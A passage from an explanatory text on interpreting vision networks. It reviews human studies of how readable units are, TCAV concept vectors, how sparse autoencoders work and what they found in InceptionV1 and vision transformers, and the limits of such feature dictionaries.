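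These percentages are close to the best that people can do, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. A participant who correctly picks the photograph of a dog over one of an empty sky may still not know whether the unit detects dogs, fur or brown objects.

### Larger networks are not easier to read

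Units might be clearer in larger networks, where fewer features have to share a unit, and in networks trained on more images, which tend to make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the experiment with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images from the web.

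More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. When the reference images were photographs, they answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, did not predict how well people understood its units.

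Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and synthetic images helped people more with this network than with the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that feature visualisation partly exploits the same small, meaningless changes that fool a network.

When Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations, people's performance dropped dramatically. The 80% therefore overstates how well people understand the units. The study also doesn't cover very large networks, since 89 million weights is small compared with the seven billion in the largest DINOv3 transformer.

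### People can score well without understanding the unit

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues report a control test that gives another reason to distrust these percentages. For two of the same networks, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. These images give almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have been right only half of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

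People probably used the weakly activating images, which were still there, to rule out one answer. If those images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph is the better choice, even for someone with no idea what the unit detects. The size of this effect depends on the network. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This order is uncertain because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points.

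Colin and colleagues then designed a test without two options to choose from. Participants study a feature's top images, with heatmaps that show where it is active. They then see one new photograph and click where they think the feature will respond. The score compares the clicked pixel with the heatmap of the new photograph and gives 50% for a click on a pixel with the average value. Suppose this average is higher than the values of 60% of the pixels, and the clicked pixel's value is higher than those of 90%. The score is then

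0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.875, or 87.5%

In a second task, participants described features in their own words. Colin and colleagues used both tasks on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single units.

| Network | Training data | Click score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0% |
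| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3% |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7% |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6% |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4% |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0% |

The four networks trained without category labels were harder to read than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but they did worst at predicting where these features would respond. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to understand than those active across much of it.

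Colin and colleagues found no significant link between a network's accuracy and how readable its features are, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found none for units. But with only six networks, a correlation has to be extremely strong to be significant. Colin and colleagues' correlations between readability and ImageNet accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, so more accurate networks may still be harder to read. The only convolutional network in their study was the ResNet-50 in the control test.

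### Starting from a concept instead of a unit

Concept vectors avoid the problem of guessing what a unit means. In Been Kim and colleagues' TCAV, researchers choose a concept first, such as stripes, and learn its direction v from images that show it. TCAV then tests whether this direction affects the network's answer. For a photograph of a zebra, it computes

sensitivity = Σ vᵢ × (change in the zebra score per unit change in xᵢ)

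where xᵢ are the layer's values. If the sensitivity is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". If this holds for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The researchers compare it with scores for directions learned from random images, because a meaningless direction also gets some score.

This method connects a concept that people understand to the network's output, which neither top-ranked nor synthetic images do. But it won't find a property the network relies on if nobody collected images of that property. The direction can also capture the wrong property. For example, if most of the striped images show animals outdoors, the direction may partly represent grass.

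### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It learns its directions from the channel values of a network that stays fixed, and approximates the values x at one position of a layer as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is and b is a constant. The set of directions is called a dictionary and is usually several times larger than the number of channels. Only a few features should be active at a time, so that a person has to look at only a few of them to understand x.

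Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version, which works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes the value of each feature from x: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and aᵢ is a bias.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by the feature's value, adds up the results and adds b. This gives x̂, the reconstruction of x.
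3. Training adjusts eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to lower the loss, |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|, where |dᵢ| is the length of the direction.

The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use one feature for each channel and copy x perfectly, and we would learn nothing new. The factor |dᵢ| prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller.

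The two-unit code for ducks (1, 1), hens (1, 0) and otters (0, 1) shows how the penalty works. Suppose the dictionary contains these three directions and b is zero. If x is (1, 1), one duck reconstructs it exactly, and so does a hen plus an otter. The duck's direction has a length of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ for the duck and 2λ for the hen plus the otter. Training therefore favours the duck. An encoder can produce this description with the three formulas that recovered the animals earlier, such as hen = ReLU(u₁ − u₂), which gives 0 for a duck.

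However, this doesn't solve the binding problem. If a hen and an otter do appear together, the autoencoder still represents them as a duck. The penalty favours the description with the least total activity, which is right only if the network's features are rarely active together.

Many newer autoencoders keep the k largest feature values and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. This fixes the number of active features directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of making all feature values slightly too small.

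### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including the layer with the best-known curve detectors. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many features as its layer had channels. Gorton took training data from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling positions with large values more often because most positions, such as those in the background, produce only small values.

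Gorton used drawn curves of many angles and radii to test the features that fill gaps between the known curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues had tested the original units the same way. This method gives stronger evidence than top-ranked photographs do, because the drawings contain nothing but the curve.

The autoencoder separated some units that had been hard to interpret into clearer features. One second-layer unit that earlier researchers could not classify contributed to features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns. Another unit responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder had one feature for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

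A third unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation, but also kept a feature for both together. Gorton suspected the combined feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The combined feature became weaker and the two separate ones became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns, so the test doesn't settle which description matches the network.

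From layer 3a onwards, InceptionV1 processes its input in parallel branches with filters of different sizes and then joins their channels. To save computation, Gorton at first trained autoencoders on only one branch, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later autoencoder trained on all of layer 3b showed that this expectation was often wrong. The features most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, many of them curve detectors, had up to about 80% of their positive weights there. Others had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss part of them.

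Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and supports it with examples. The examples seem representative to Gorton, but the paper doesn't measure what share of all features is interpretable.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the next five layers, 4a to 4e. Each autoencoder covered a whole layer, had 16 times as many features as the layer had channels, and kept the 32 most active features at each position. In layers 4b and 4c, features that drew heavily on the 5 × 5 branch often detected animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. In 4d, colour features drew mostly on the branch with 1 × 1 filters, which makes sense because colour can be computed from a single position. Bozoukov also traced a connection from features for animals facing left and right in 4b to a feature for animal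 faces in 4c, which resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*.

This specialisation is only partial, as features for animal parts in 4d typically had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Bozoukov, too, relies on examples and doesn't classify all the features. Training used only the ten positions with the largest values in each photograph, so the dictionaries may describe weaker responses poorly.

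### Are sparse features easier to read than units?

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran a small direct comparison on a layer of the DINOv3 network in which the tennis-ball feature appeared. They call the network "ResNeXt Large", although the convolutional networks released with DINOv3 are ConvNeXts. Their dictionary came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the computation of part of a network, not just the values in one layer.

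Researchers used their diffusion method to generate four images for each of 100 random units and 100 random sparse features. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly each set of four showed a common concept.

| | Average rating (1 to 4) | Rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse features | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference is large, but Zhou and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot. No people took part, and the images were synthetic. Even when a set of images shares an obvious theme, we may not be able to tell from it when the feature is active on photographs, which is what Borowski and colleagues tested.

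### Do the directions belong to the network?

A sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, even if the network has no features of the kind it is meant to find. Shi and colleagues describe a worrying result from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, such as how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. This may be because the encoder can still learn to activate each feature for a consistent group of inputs, even if the feature's direction is arbitrary. Szegedy and colleagues found something similar for random directions in 2013.

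This shows that these tests are too easy, so they can't distinguish a good dictionary from a nearly random one. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries are arbitrary. More specific tests could separate the two. Gorton's features, for instance, respond to drawn curves at just one angle, which a random direction seems unlikely to do. But Gorton didn't run this comparison, and neither did Zhou and colleagues in their pilot.

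The dictionary can also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the problems of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and "dead" features that are never active. For example, if a layer represents the angle of a curve on a continuous scale, one autoencoder might learn features for 0, 30 and 60 degrees and another for 15, 45 and 75 degrees. Both could reconstruct the layer equally well. In that case, Gorton's missing curve detectors would reflect real responses of the network, but their particular angles would come from the autoencoder.

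Researchers can guard against accidents of a single training run by training several autoencoders and trusting mainly the features that appear in all of them. Colin and colleagues measured the stability of their features across runs for this reason. However, the same mistake can appear in several runs, as with the hen and the otter that look like a duck.

An autoencoder with more directions in its dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, as it might split "dog" into breeds. Gorton's general boundary feature and its fur version could be two features of the network or one feature that the autoencoder split. Such splitting is harmless for many purposes, because both levels of detail can be correct, but it means that we can't count the network's features by counting the directions in a dictionary.

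Larger dictionaries don't necessarily describe the network completely. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features, and about 65% of them were dead. The dictionaries' reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the model's values unexplained. The version of the method that keeps only the k largest values produces fewer dead features, and Zhou and colleagues trained their transcoder until it explained 85% of the variation. The unexplained variation may be noise, but it may also contain features that the dictionary lacks.

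### Readable features that the network may not use

A feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the network's answer. For example, a cloud feature might be active in most photographs of aircraft, while the final layer gives it almost no weight. Someone looking at the top images, those that activate the feature most strongly, could wrongly conclude that the network recognises aircraft partly by the clouds. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that a coherent set of top images doesn't establish that a feature influences the network's behaviour.

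To test this influence, researchers change the feature's value, pass the resulting channel values to the later layers and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that many sparse features changed its text in ways that fitted the features' interpretations. The studies of InceptionV1 offer less evidence of this kind. Bozoukov describes removing activity in one layer to find what it affects in the next, but not how this changes the network's final answer.

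A method that needs less computation estimates each feature's influence by multiplying its value by the gradient of the class score. Colin and colleagues used this to choose the three most influential features for each photograph in their study, so participants did not spend time on features that hardly affect the score. The estimate is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the feature, and later ReLUs can prevent this.

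### What a full explanation would need

Even a perfect dictionary only lists the features a layer represents. It doesn't explain how the network computes or uses them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from showing that a layer contains it to explaining the network's computation. A good description of a feature is near the bottom of this scale.

The next step would be to explain how each feature arises from earlier ones. In a convolutional network, the connection between two features is a small grid of weights, one for each offset (u, v) within the filter:

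connection(u, v) = eⱼ · W(u, v) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of a feature in one layer, W(u, v) contains the filter weights between all pairs of channels at that offset, and eⱼ holds the encoder weights of a feature in the next layer. If both features are single channels, the formula gives an ordinary filter weight. The grid shows where the earlier feature has to be for the later one to respond, such as windows above and wheels below for a car. But the formula leaves out the ReLU between the two layers, so it is accurate only within one polytope.

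An explanation also has to reproduce the network's behavior. If researchers replace a layer's values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the network's answers should stay nearly the same. If they change more than that, the reconstruction has left out something important, however readable the rest is. The explanation should also predict what happens when someone removes a feature or shows the network an unfamiliar kind of image. The handmade curve circuit meets part of this standard, but it covers only one small family of features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to test whether their features accurately capture what the model computes.

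Interpreting these representations also takes a long time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people spent an average of 25 minutes each trying to interpret two sparse features from a network's responses to bird photographs. At that rate, one person would need 1,600 hours to go through a dictionary of 7,680 features, the size that Colin and colleagues used for a single layer of most of their networks. A language model can label the features much faster, but people would still have to check its labels.
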